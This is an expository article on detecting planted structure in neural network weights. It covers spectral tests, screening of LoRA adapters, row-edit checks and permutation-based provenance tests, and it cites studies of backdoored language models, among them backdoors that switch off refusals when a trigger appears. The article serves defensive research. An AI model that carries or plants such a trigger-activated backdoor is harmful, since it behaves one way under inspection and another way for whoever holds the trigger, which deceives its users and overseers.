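# Detecting hidden or designed structure in neural network weights and activations

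## What hidden structure in a network is, and how a test for it works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the function performs a task well, such as recognising traffic signs or continuing a text. Whoever controls the tuning can also plant something the task doesn't require, such as a secret input pattern that changes the network's answer or a mark that later proves who made the model. Detecting such planted structure means deciding, usually from the finished network alone, whether someone put something there or ordinary training produced everything in it.

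The question matters because many users of a network did not train it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes organisations that take models from outside vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data, so they have only the model to inspect.

### Where structure comes from

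A small network with one hidden layer is enough to show the parts. Given a list of numbers x as input, it computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ),

where each j stands for one hidden unit and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The numbers aⱼ, wⱼ and bⱼ are the network's weights, and the values σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ) are its activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas the activations change with every input. Training starts from random weights and moves them in many small steps, each chosen to reduce the error on a batch of examples. Larger networks stack many such layers.

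Much of the structure in a trained network comes from its data. In an example from Reese and colleagues, a classifier trained on images where cows mostly stand on grass may come to rely on the grass to identify cows. They call such a learned shortcut a "natural Trojan" when an outsider could exploit it like a planted one.

Other structure comes from the architecture, the layout of units and connections that the designer fixes before training. In the formula above, swapping two hidden units together with their weights only reorders the sum, so f stays the same. Zhao (2025) surveys transformations of this kind in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. A layer of n units has n! orderings, so even ten units give 3,628,800 arrangements of the weights for the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes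 another symmetry, which applies when σ is the common ReLU function. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying wⱼ and bⱼ by any positive number and dividing aⱼ by the same number leaves the output unchanged. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) separates universal symmetries, which hold at every setting of the weights, from "accidental" ones, which hold only at particular settings. Clean and planted networks of the same design share all the universal symmetries, so these cannot help a tester tell them apart. An accidental symmetry needs an explanation, which may be the data, chance or somebody's intention.

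The best-known form of planted structure is the backdoor, which makes a model behave differently on inputs carrying a secret trigger and normally otherwise. In TrojAI's early image models, the trigger was a coloured polygon on a traffic sign, and a backdoored model would misclassify the marked sign. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general definition for a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. It defines a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains h and returns it along with a secret key. The second uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ with h(x′) = −h(x). The change can differ from one input to the next, so a trigger need not be a fixed sticker or phrase.

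A planted symmetry works in nearly the opposite way. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies networks with a secret vector z. Adding z to any input changes the input a lot but barely changes the output. The symmetry is approximate because the two outputs need not be equal.

An exact constraint is an equation that the weights satisfy to the last digit. Suppose a developer forces the entries in each row of the first weight matrix to sum to zero. Adding the same constant to every input number then has no effect on the network's output, so this constraint also creates a symmetry. Weights that start at random and change in small steps during training would seldom satisfy such an equation unless forced to. Developers more often impose limits than equations, for example a cap on how fast the output may change as the input changes. A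 limit is harder to recognise because an unconstrained network may stay within it by chance.

A watermark is a planted mark of origin. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that their secret vector, z, can serve as one. Once the trainer reveals z, anyone can run the model on the inputs zero and z and check that the outputs are unusually close. The same vector can be used as a backdoor or as proof of ownership, and no test on the network can determine which its maker intended. At most, a tester can establish that the network contains something ordinary training would not have produced.

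### A test as a choice between two distributions

The phrase "would not have produced" is about probability. The starting weights are random, and usually so is the order of the examples, so one training recipe can yield many different networks, some more likely than others. Goldwasser and colleagues compare two distributions of networks, one from an honest training procedure and one from the procedure that plants the backdoor. The first, where nobody has planted anything, is the null distribution. A tester receives one network and guesses which distribution it came from. Any procedure for making that guess is called a distinguisher.

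Most distinguishers compute a single number from the network, called the statistic, and flag the network if that number exceeds a threshold. The statistic might be the largest entry in a weight matrix, or the size of the smallest input change that flips the network's answer, negated so that a high value is suspicious. The false-positive rate is the share of clean networks that the test flags, and the true-positive rate, or power, is the share of planted networks that it flags.

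The rates depend on the threshold. In an invented example, the statistic follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for clean networks and on 2 for planted ones.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 0.16 |

The last column is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. This is the distinguisher's advantage: how much more often it flags planted networks than clean ones, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. (Formal definitions take the absolute value, because a tester whose guesses are reliably wrong can simply reverse them.)

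Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen planted network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, it is 0.92. TrojAI used the AUROC to rank detectors on its public leaderboard. However, two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the low false-positive rates that a user may need.

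The best possible test divides the probability of the observation under the planted distribution by its probability under the null, and reports structure when this likelihood ratio is large. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira, 2019) reviews, no other test with the same or a lower false-positive rate has more power. In the example, the ratio passes 1 exactly where the score passes 1, and that threshold gives the largest advantage, 0.68.

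The largest advantage that any distinguisher can reach, however slow, is the total variation distance between the two distributions. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) states the equivalent result that the smallest sum of the false-positive rate and the share of planted cases missed that any test can achieve is one minus this distance. In the example, both rates are 15.9%, and their sum is about 0.32. That limit applies to testers who see only the score. A statistic discards most of the information in a network, so the distributions of whole networks may be much further apart than the distributions of any one number computed from them. A test may therefore fail only because the tester chose a poor statistic.

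The distance also does not account for computing time. When it is close to 0, the planted structure is statistically undetectable. When it is large but every test that runs in a feasible time fails, the structure is computationally undetectable.

### Seeing the weights and only asking questions

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose a system's inputs and analyse its outputs. White-box access covers the whole system, including weights and activations, and allows further training.

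White-box access is never worse for the tester than black-box access, because someone who holds the weights can run the network on any input and so carry out every black-box test. The best white-box advantage is therefore at least as large as the best black-box advantage. This also holds when only fast tests are allowed, since running a network is quick. The difference is sometimes large. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one backdoor that no efficient black-box test can find, under a standard cryptographic assumption, but they concede that someone who reads the model itself may be able to detect it.

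This is a claim about the best test, and a particular test on weights can easily do worse than one on behaviour. In TrojAI, methods that looked only for statistical anomalies in the weights were much less effective on large models, where searching for the trigger worked better. Cost and convenience are also reasons to test a network only by querying it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because one standard procedure then works for models of any internal design. But it does not claim that such access is always sufficient.

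White-box access does not include the training data, the code or the developer's records, which Casper and colleagues count separately as "outside-the-box" access. This is a serious gap for detecting planted structure, because the null distribution is a claim about what training would have produced if nothing had been planted.

### Why the null is the hardest part

Everything so far assumed that the tester knows what clean networks look like. Cen and Alur, who treat an audit as a hypothesis test, stress that the false-positive and true-positive rates are undefined without a model of how the evidence arises. Nobody has a usable model of this kind for ordinarily trained networks. The final weights depend on the data, their order, the random start, the step size and many small engineering decisions, through millions of steps that no formula summarises. Without such a model, the likelihood ratio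 can't be computed either. Planted networks are no easier to model, because "somebody planted something" covers an endless family of distributions and the Neyman–Pearson lemma deals with just one.

One could sample from the null distribution by training clean networks, given the training recipe and enough compute. The compute needed rises steeply with network size. TrojAI supplied 1,104 training models for one of its image rounds in 2020 and 12 for a language-model round in 2024.

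A sampled null also depends on how its maker chose to train the networks in it. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout the programme, because a badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes looks much like one with a backdoor. The evaluation team therefore trained its models to be as accurate as possible and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a finished network. That was sensible for comparing detectors, but the false-positive rates from those tests apply to carefully trained, accurate networks. A tester who scans whatever people upload to a public repository should expect a higher rate.

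The proofs in this field mostly avoid the difficulty by studying cases where the null distribution is known. In the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, the honest first layer consists of independent random numbers that training doesn't change, so its distribution is known exactly. For other networks, testers use one of four substitutes for a known null distribution.

- Random weights: the tester compares the weight matrices with matrices of independent random numbers, whose behaviour mathematicians can predict precisely.
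- A base model: if the suspect network started from a public pre-trained one, the tester examines only the difference between the two, which in TrojAI's later rounds was fairly small.
- A reference set: the tester collects networks known to be clean or known to be planted, and uses them to calibrate a threshold or to train a detector.
- An invariance of training: since standard training treats all hidden units alike, a reordered copy of a network was exactly as likely to come out as the original, and Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use such copies to test, without any retraining, whether two models came from independent random starts.

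Each substitute slightly changes the question being tested. Every useful network departs from random weights, so a departure alone does not show that someone planted a structure. Comparing a network with a base model assumes that the base model has no planted structure, and a reference set is useful only to the extent that its models resemble the one being tested. The reordering method gives exact error rates under its assumptions, but it tests the claim that two models are unrelated, which differs from the claim that a model has no backdoor.

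### What an alarm is worth

Even with a perfect null and accurately measured rates, an alarm can be weak evidence if planted structure is rare. If a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% (an advantage of 0.85) scans 100,000 models, 100 of which contain planted structure, it will flag 90 of the planted models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 1.8% of its 5,085 alarms will be correct.

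The advantage does not reflect this because it does not account for the sizes of the two groups. Roughly half of the 19,264 models in TrojAI's main datasets contained a trojan, and about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be right in a collection like that. Nobody knows what proportion of models in actual use contain trojans, and 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption for the arithmetic. If it is even roughly right, a result from a balanced benchmark is little help in deciding how to respond to an alarm.

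If 1 in 1,000 networks had planted structure and a test caught 90% of them, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be right. Measuring a rate that low takes thousands of clean networks. The main test sets in TrojAI's image-classification rounds had between 100 and 288 models. If half of 288 were clean, a single false alarm would put the measured rate at 0.7%.

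A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. If two detectors had the rates above and fully independent errors, they would jointly flag 81% of planted models and 0.25% of clean ones, and about 24% of the models flagged by both would be planted. Full independence is hard to achieve, though, because a network that confuses two classes after poor training may well set off both detectors.

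## Testing the statistics of weight matrices

When the null distribution is unknown, the simplest substitute is a matrix of independent random numbers. A direction that someone planted in the weights may show up as an eigenvalue too large to be expected from such a matrix.

### The test on pure noise

A layer with d inputs and n hidden units has a weight matrix W with n rows, one for each unit. Each row holds d weights. The test takes four steps.

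1. Divide W by the standard deviation of its entries, so that they have variance 1.
2. Compute the covariance matrix S = WᵀW / n. For any direction v of length 1, the number vᵀSv is the variance of the rows along v.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of S. The largest is the highest variance along any direction, and its eigenvector is that direction.
4. Flag the matrix if the largest eigenvalue exceeds what noise alone would produce.

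In pure noise the true variance is 1 in every direction, but the eigenvalues do not all equal 1. With a limited number of rows, chance makes the rows spread further along some directions than others. For large matrices, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that the eigenvalues fill the range from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², where γ = d/n is the ratio of dimensions to rows (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*).

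A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 units has γ = 0.25, so noise alone gives eigenvalues between 0.25 and 2.25. The largest eigenvalue varies by only about 0.01 between random matrices of this size, so the upper edge is a sharp threshold.

Now suppose that someone planted a spiked covariance, so that the rows have variance 1 + θ along one hidden direction and 1 along all others. If θ is greater than √γ, which is 0.5 in the example, the largest eigenvalue settles at (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ), above the edge. If θ is smaller than √γ, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge, so the spike produces no outlier. Mathematicians call this change the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition.

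| Spike size θ | True variance along the hidden direction | Largest eigenvalue | Visible above 2.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.25 | No |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.27 | Borderline |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 3.38 | Yes |

Above the threshold, the top eigenvector also gives an estimate of the hidden direction. For θ = 1, the cosine between the two is about 0.77. Below the threshold, the eigenvector carries almost no information about that direction. A spike of 0.3 would become detectable with about 11,100 rows, but the number of rows in a finished network is fixed.

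The threshold applies to a search over all directions. A tester who suspects a particular direction v can compute vᵀSv. For clean noise with 4,000 rows, this number has a mean of 1 and a standard error of about 0.02, so a spike of 0.3 would stand out by more than 13 standard errors. A search limited to directions with few nonzero entries can also find spikes below the threshold, but it may take too long to run, and the hardness proofs in a later section rely on this difficulty.

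### What training does to the spectrum

Real weight matrices start out close to this null distribution, but training moves them away from it. Each training step adds to W an average of products δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ lists how each unit's value should change to reduce the error. Inputs from real data vary much more along some directions than others, and examples of the same class push the weights the same way thousands of times. The updates therefore accumulate along a few directions and produce outliers that nobody planted.

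Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, examined these spectra in image classifiers such as AlexNet and Inception, and in smaller networks that they trained from scratch. Their longer paper, *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), sorts spectra into six phases. In the first, the eigenvalues fit the Marchenko–Pastur range. In a middle phase, called "bulk+spikes", most eigenvalues still fit that range but a few lie clearly outside it. Smaller and older networks tend to keep some size scale that separates signal from noise, so the spectral test can locate structure in them, but most of that structure is what the network learned.

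*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports that nearly all large pre-trained networks have heavy-tailed spectra, in which the number of eigenvalues falls off gradually as they get larger, roughly as a power law, without a clear edge. By a rough calculation, if the density of eigenvalues falls as 1/λ³, one in a hundred eigenvalues in the tail is more than ten times as large as the value where the tail begins, so a planted eigenvalue of that size would not stand out.

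*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), a later discussion of this work, highlights Martin and Mahoney's explanation that the weight matrices pick up correlations in the data. If that is right, no single theoretical curve can replace the Marchenko–Pastur law as the null, because the expected spectrum depends on data that the tester usually doesn't have. Martin and Mahoney add that the spectrum can also depend strongly on training settings.

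*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) raises a separate objection to metrics computed from weights alone, which is that they can change when someone rewrites the weights in a way that preserves the function. The ReLU symmetry from the previous section allows such a rewrite. In the layer of pure noise above, rescaling one of the 4,000 units so that its incoming weights are ten times larger leaves the function unchanged but raises the largest eigenvalue from 2.25 to about 25. A tester can guard against this particular change by first scaling every row to the same length. Reordering the hidden units needs no such precaution because it leaves WᵀW unchanged.

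### Whether a test can separate learned from planted spikes

Eggen and colleagues conclude that using the Marchenko–Pastur law to find a planted spike in a trained network is "not realistic". They study ResNet18 and Vision Transformer image classifiers with extra variance planted along a direction that separates two classes. They argue that an eigenvalue above the theoretical edge could equally well come from a learned feature, and that there is no general way to tell the two apart.

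They frame the argument as a hypothesis test. Under the null hypothesis, the weights come from an unknown distribution whose covariance results from training. The alternative adds the term θννᵀ to that covariance, where ν is the planted direction. They conjecture that for some settings no practical test can distinguish the two hypotheses, even if the tester knows both θ and ν.

This argument is convincing against the plain spectral test, which would flag almost every large trained network, whether or not it contained a planted structure. Counting outliers would not easily fix the test. Eggen and colleagues cite experiments on a related matrix, the second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights, in which a classifier with k classes had k outliers. If weight matrices followed such a simple rule, an extra outlier would be suspicious. But a planted spike along a direction that the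 network already uses may only enlarge an existing outlier, leaving the count unchanged.

Eggen and colleagues' broader conjecture is less secure. They support it partly by arguing that the weight space has many dimensions in which a spike could hide. That matters to a tester who must search for the direction, but the conjecture covers testers who know it, and in the Gaussian example such a tester easily found even a small spike. In a trained network, the spike is hard to detect because nobody knows how much variance a clean network would have along ν. A tester could estimate that variance by training clean networks on similar data. Eggen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the customer has outsourced the training and lacks the data, computing power or expertise to repeat it.

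Eggen and colleagues' experiments also leave the conjecture largely untested. They tried pruning, further training, clipping large weights, adding noise and two methods of reconstructing the trigger, but no spectral test. In the networks they would hand over, the altered matrix is the final layer, which has seven to ten rows, one per class. Such a matrix has at most ten nonzero eigenvalues, too few to form a bulk of noise from which an outlier could be distinguished. The researchers acknowledge that they have no proof of undetectability.

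### Subtracting a known base model

Many networks in circulation are fine-tuned: someone took a public base model and trained it further on a smaller dataset. Subtracting the base gives the update

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base),

and most of what the base learned from its data cancels out. The singular value decomposition then splits the update into simple parts,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in order of size. Each part responds to one input direction vᵢ and adds to the layer's output along one direction uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The squares of the singular values σᵢ are the eigenvalues of ΔWᵀΔW, so this is the same spectral analysis applied to the change in the weights. It can't help with a layer that the base lacks, such as the final layer of a classifier with new classes, which is where Eggen and colleagues place their spike.

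Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the leading output directions to monitor language models in *Watch the Weights*. They decompose the updates of two matrices in every layer and keep the top 20 directions from each. As the model processes ordinary chat text, the monitor records the range of cosine similarities between the model's activations and each direction. It flags any input that falls outside the range for at least one direction.

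Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that switch off the refusal of harmful requests. Among five models fine-tuned with low-rank updates, it flagged every triggered completion in four and 66.67% in the fifth. They attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration text, and detection was much better in a rerun with different words. Their summary range of 93% to 100% excludes this model. Across 45 models in which all weights had been trained, the average detection rates for the three trigger types were 100%, 100% and 93.33%. The monitor falsely flagged between 0.2% and 0.7% of ordinary chat inputs.

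These rates are per input, so they don't show how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model. The monitor can't assess a model before a trigger arrives. It can also need many inputs before its false-positive rate is low. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the newest of n has a 2/n chance of setting a new maximum or minimum along any one direction. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 inputs, although the actual rate may be lower.

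Zhong and Raghunathan also ran the method without subtracting the base model's weights. It detected triggers perfectly in some models but was close to random in others, which is good evidence that the subtraction matters. Yet a large direction in the update is still weak evidence of planting, because ordinary fine-tuning also leaves large directions. When they applied the method to the public chat models OLMo, Qwen and Llama, the leading directions corresponded to such things as refusals, mathematics, emoji and prompts for an image generator. And in one backdoored model, the direction they singled out as separating triggered prompts from the rest was only the twelfth largest in its matrix.

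The base still influences the update after subtraction. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that searches for trigger words by measuring how strongly ΔW acts on the internal representation of each token, a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. A backdoor triggered by one token should give that token an unusually large score. But the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base had a correlation of 0.78, because both amplified directions that belong to the base. The method therefore compares each token's score with that token's scores in a small group of clean fine-tunes, and it recovered no trigger words without this comparison.

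### Screening adapters

Fine-tuning often uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the base weights and learns an update with only a few nonzero singular values, commonly 16 in each matrix. Users share the update as a small file called an adapter, so the tester gets ΔW directly. As with the ten-row final layer, 16 values are too few to compare with the Marchenko–Pastur range, so detectors compare adapters with other adapters. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), from the security vendor CrowdStrike, announces a two-stage check.

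Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute five numbers from each of four matrices in one layer of the model:

- the largest singular value;
- the overall size of the update;
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all of them;
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are extreme.

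They fitted a simple classifier to these 20 numbers, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families. It made no errors on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters per family.

On their own, the size measures performed poorly. The largest singular value, the closest counterpart to the statistic in the classical spectral test, had an average AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65, depending on the family. The three shape measures reached between 0.75 and 0.98, and the best one varied by family. The poisoned updates differed from clean ones more in concentration than in size.

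The perfect score is limited evidence because the new adapters, though trained with different random seeds, came from the same datasets, the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates as the calibration set. No false alarms among 150 clean adapters is also compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if one adapter in 1,000 is poisoned, there would be about 20 false alarms for every poisoned adapter found. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the detector and leave attackers who do as an open problem.

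In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested how well a weight statistic carries over to other settings. The statistic is calculated by measuring the size of the update to each adapted matrix, adjusting for the matrix's dimensions, and taking the standard deviation of these sizes across the adapter. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this standard deviation perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters.

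| Adapters | AUROC of the same statistic | Further result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 1.00 | Used to set the threshold |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 1.00 | Rank-16 threshold catches no poisoned adapters |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 1.00 | Rank-16 threshold flags every clean adapter |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 0.65 | No related statistic exceeds 0.70 |
| Llama 1B | 0.56 | Other statistics reach 1.00 on six adapters |

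The rank is the maximum number of nonzero singular values in the update. The adapter's configuration file includes it, so a tester can calibrate a separate threshold for each rank. The drop on the larger Qwen model is more serious. The random start of training affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did on that model. That test included only four clean adapters, so 0.65 is a rough figure, but it is hard to reconcile with a signature of poisoning that holds for every model. The recovery on Llama is weak evidence in the other direction. Even with three clean and three poisoned adapters, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all the poisoned ones highest by chance one time in 20, and Lelle tried several statistics.

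### Edits to a few rows

Editing weights directly, without training, may produce a different pattern of changes. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft advises customers to compare every model with its declared base, because legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted units tend to involve large changes to a few weight vectors. This suggests measuring the change in each row separately, as well as the spectrum of the whole update.

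*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares both checks on edited models, using a trusted clean copy as the reference. The spectral check flagged one of the two altered matrices in the language model Phi-2, and the row check flagged both. The most extreme row was 226 standard deviations from the mean, so the threshold did not have to be chosen carefully. Having the original weights makes the problem much easier because the tester no longer has to decide which of the base model's many outliers are suspicious.

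These comparisons all fail if the declared base is wrong. Subtracting an unrelated model removes nothing from the suspect network and adds the spectrum of a second trained network. A tester has to confirm that the suspect network descends from the declared base before trusting the difference.

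## Testing for symmetries, exact constraints and shared origin

To check that a network descends from its declared base, a tester has to compare two sets of weights, but a direct comparison can give both false positives and false negatives. It can miss a copy because reordering hidden units changes the weight matrices but not the function the network computes. If someone copies a layer of 4,096 units and shuffles them at random, on average only one unit stays in its old place. If different units have unrelated weights, the cosine similarity between the original and shuffled matrices will then be close to zero.

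*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports this effect in a Qwen and a Llama model. Shuffling clearly lowered the similarity measured by comparing parameters directly, while scores from methods that ignore the order of units stayed stable. *FNF* (2026), which compares how two models function rather than what their weights are, also identified a copy after both shuffling and rescaling.

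A tester can account for the symmetries by matching each unit to its closest counterpart before comparing, or by comparing quantities that the symmetries don't change. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one such quantity is |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖, the absolute value of a unit's outgoing weight times the norm of its incoming weight vector. If aⱼ is 2 and wⱼ has norm 5, the product is 10, and multiplying wⱼ by ten while dividing aⱼ by ten leaves it at 10. A sorted list of these products also doesn't depend on the order of the units.

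A direct comparison can also make unrelated models look alike. In January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the South Korean company Sionic AI, suggested that Upstage's language model Solar Open 100B was a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to KoreaTechDesk, he cited a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale activations. Digital Today reported that many AI practitioners found the argument unpersuasive.

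Sionic AI later conceded in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* that its figure of 0.99 for the cosine similarity between Solar's and GLM's LayerNorm weights needs a baseline from other pairs of models. In many language models, LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and close to one another in value, so their shared average dominates the comparison. If the entries of two unrelated vectors vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, their cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + 0.1²), or 0.99.

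### Exact error rates from reordering

The symmetry that prevents direct comparison can also provide the missing baseline, without any other models. Zhu and colleagues base their test on this idea. Their null hypothesis is that models A and B started from independent random initializations, and the argument has four steps.

1. The random start treats hidden units alike, so a shuffled starting network is exactly as likely as the original.
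2. Training also treats them alike. If someone shuffles the units before training, the result is the same network with its units shuffled. Standard training algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam have this property.
3. A shuffled copy of the finished model A was therefore as likely to come out of training as A itself.
4. If B is independent of A, replacing A with a shuffled copy leaves the joint distribution of the pair unchanged.

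A tester can compute the similarity between A and B, make 99 shuffled copies of A, and compute the similarity of each copy to B. Under the null hypothesis, the original's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores. The p-value is one plus the number of copies that score at least as high as the original, all divided by 100. It is 0.05 if four copies score that high and 0.01 if none do, which is the smallest value possible with 99 copies.

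Fine-tuning makes the p-value small because it adjusts each unit but keeps it in the same position. Unit 17 of the fine-tuned model still resembles unit 17 of the base model, and shuffling the units destroys the match. Two separately trained models may learn similar units, but nothing makes those units appear in the same positions, because their order has no effect on what a network does. A matching order is therefore good evidence that two models share an origin.

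The error rate is exact for any similarity measure and any training data. It doesn't depend on how B was made, so A's developer doesn't have to trust B's developer. The argument would fail if the step size for each unit in A's training depended on the unit's position. Zhu and colleagues give a more general proof that covers dropout, which switches off random units during training.

The tests covered 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. Of the 210 pairs these models form, 69 are related. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B.

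| Model | Related to Llama 2? | Difference in outputs (log scale) | p-value from 99 shuffles | p-value from matching units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | No | −11.10 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | −8.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama | Yes | −10.62 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

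A model's outputs were poor evidence of its origin. Llama 1 and Amber, which do not descend from Llama 2, made predictions closer to Llama 2's than its descendants CodeLlama and Llemma did. Llemma's weights still showed its origin after training on 750 billion more tokens, over a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 0.01, and we would expect one or two of the 141 unrelated pairs to reach that by chance. More shuffles would help but take more computation, so Zhu and colleagues also use a faster method, shown in the last column. It pairs the units of A with those of B so that the total cosine similarity is as large as possible. Under the null hypothesis, this pairing is a random ordering, so its rank correlation with the original order gives a p-value directly. The p-values from different layers are independent and can be combined. This method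 found all 69 related pairs. The conversion from correlation to p-value is approximate, so the extreme values are not exact, but thousands of units matching in order is still overwhelming evidence. The method also indicated that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was related to Llama 2 70B.

### When someone has rearranged the copy

Neither version of this test can detect a copy whose hidden units were shuffled after fine-tuning, though the false-positive rate stays correct. To handle this case, Zhu and colleagues use the fact that two weight matrices feed each hidden unit in these language models. Anyone who reorders one matrix apparently has to reorder the other in the same way to preserve the model's function. Their robust test matches units between the two models twice, once using each matrix, and checks whether the two matchings agree.

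All related pairs in their collection again gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, and the p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be. The test also identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

However, no theorem guarantees these p-values. If two independent models learn similar units, both matchings could pair them. Zhu and colleagues checked for this by training two OLMo models on the same data from different random starts. The robust test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 at successive points in training. Getting one value of 0.03 in four tests is not unusual, but the steady fall would justify a longer run. The results for the 141 pairs, which include fully trained models, are more reassuring.

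Reordering is a special case of a larger symmetry. In many language models, someone can rotate the space in which layers exchange information and adjust every layer to compensate. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) looks for such rotations by computing the one that best aligns the vectors two models assign to the same tokens. It then finds the reordering closest to that rotation and measures the agreement between the two by a number c, which is at most n, the number of dimensions.

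For unrelated models, they assume that every rotation is equally likely. Since the method searches all n! reorderings, it multiplies the chance of agreement with any one of them by n!, which gives

p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2).

For n = 896, the bound falls below 1 only when c exceeds about 102. In one experiment, Zhang and Goldstein replaced the tokenizer and token vectors of a Qwen model, then retrained it. After 1.64 billion tokens of retraining, c was 94.5 and the result was not significant. After 3.28 billion tokens, c was 179.6 and the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. The method scored perfectly on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated language models, where the best earlier method had an AUROC of 0.995.

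These p-values depend on a stronger assumption than those from reordering. Adam preserves symmetry under reordering but not under rotation, because it adjusts its steps separately for each weight. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge this and argue that the effect is small in practice. In their control experiment, models trained on the same data from different random seeds showed no significant relation, which supports their argument.

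Other recent methods score the similarity between models and use a threshold chosen from examples. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares singular values and reports an AUROC of 0.987 on 120 pairs. At the chosen threshold, the method recognised 27 of 30 related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of 90 unrelated ones. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models by the tokens they rank highest. Models in the same family were more alike than chance would explain (p < 10⁻⁴), but the AUROC for individual pairs was only 0.859. A method can therefore find a highly significant result across a whole collection and still misjudge many individual pairs.

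In these tests, "shared origin" means a shared random start, so models from two developers who used the same code and seed would appear related even if neither developer copied the other. Neither Zhu and colleagues' test nor Zhang and Goldstein's shows whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third. A positive result can justify subtracting the declared base, but investigators still have to search for planted structure afterward.

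### Symmetries of the function

Reordering and rotation change the weights but not the function. The function may also have symmetries of its own, under changes to the input. It is equivariant under a family of transformations g if

f(ρ(g)x) = ρ′(g)f(x)

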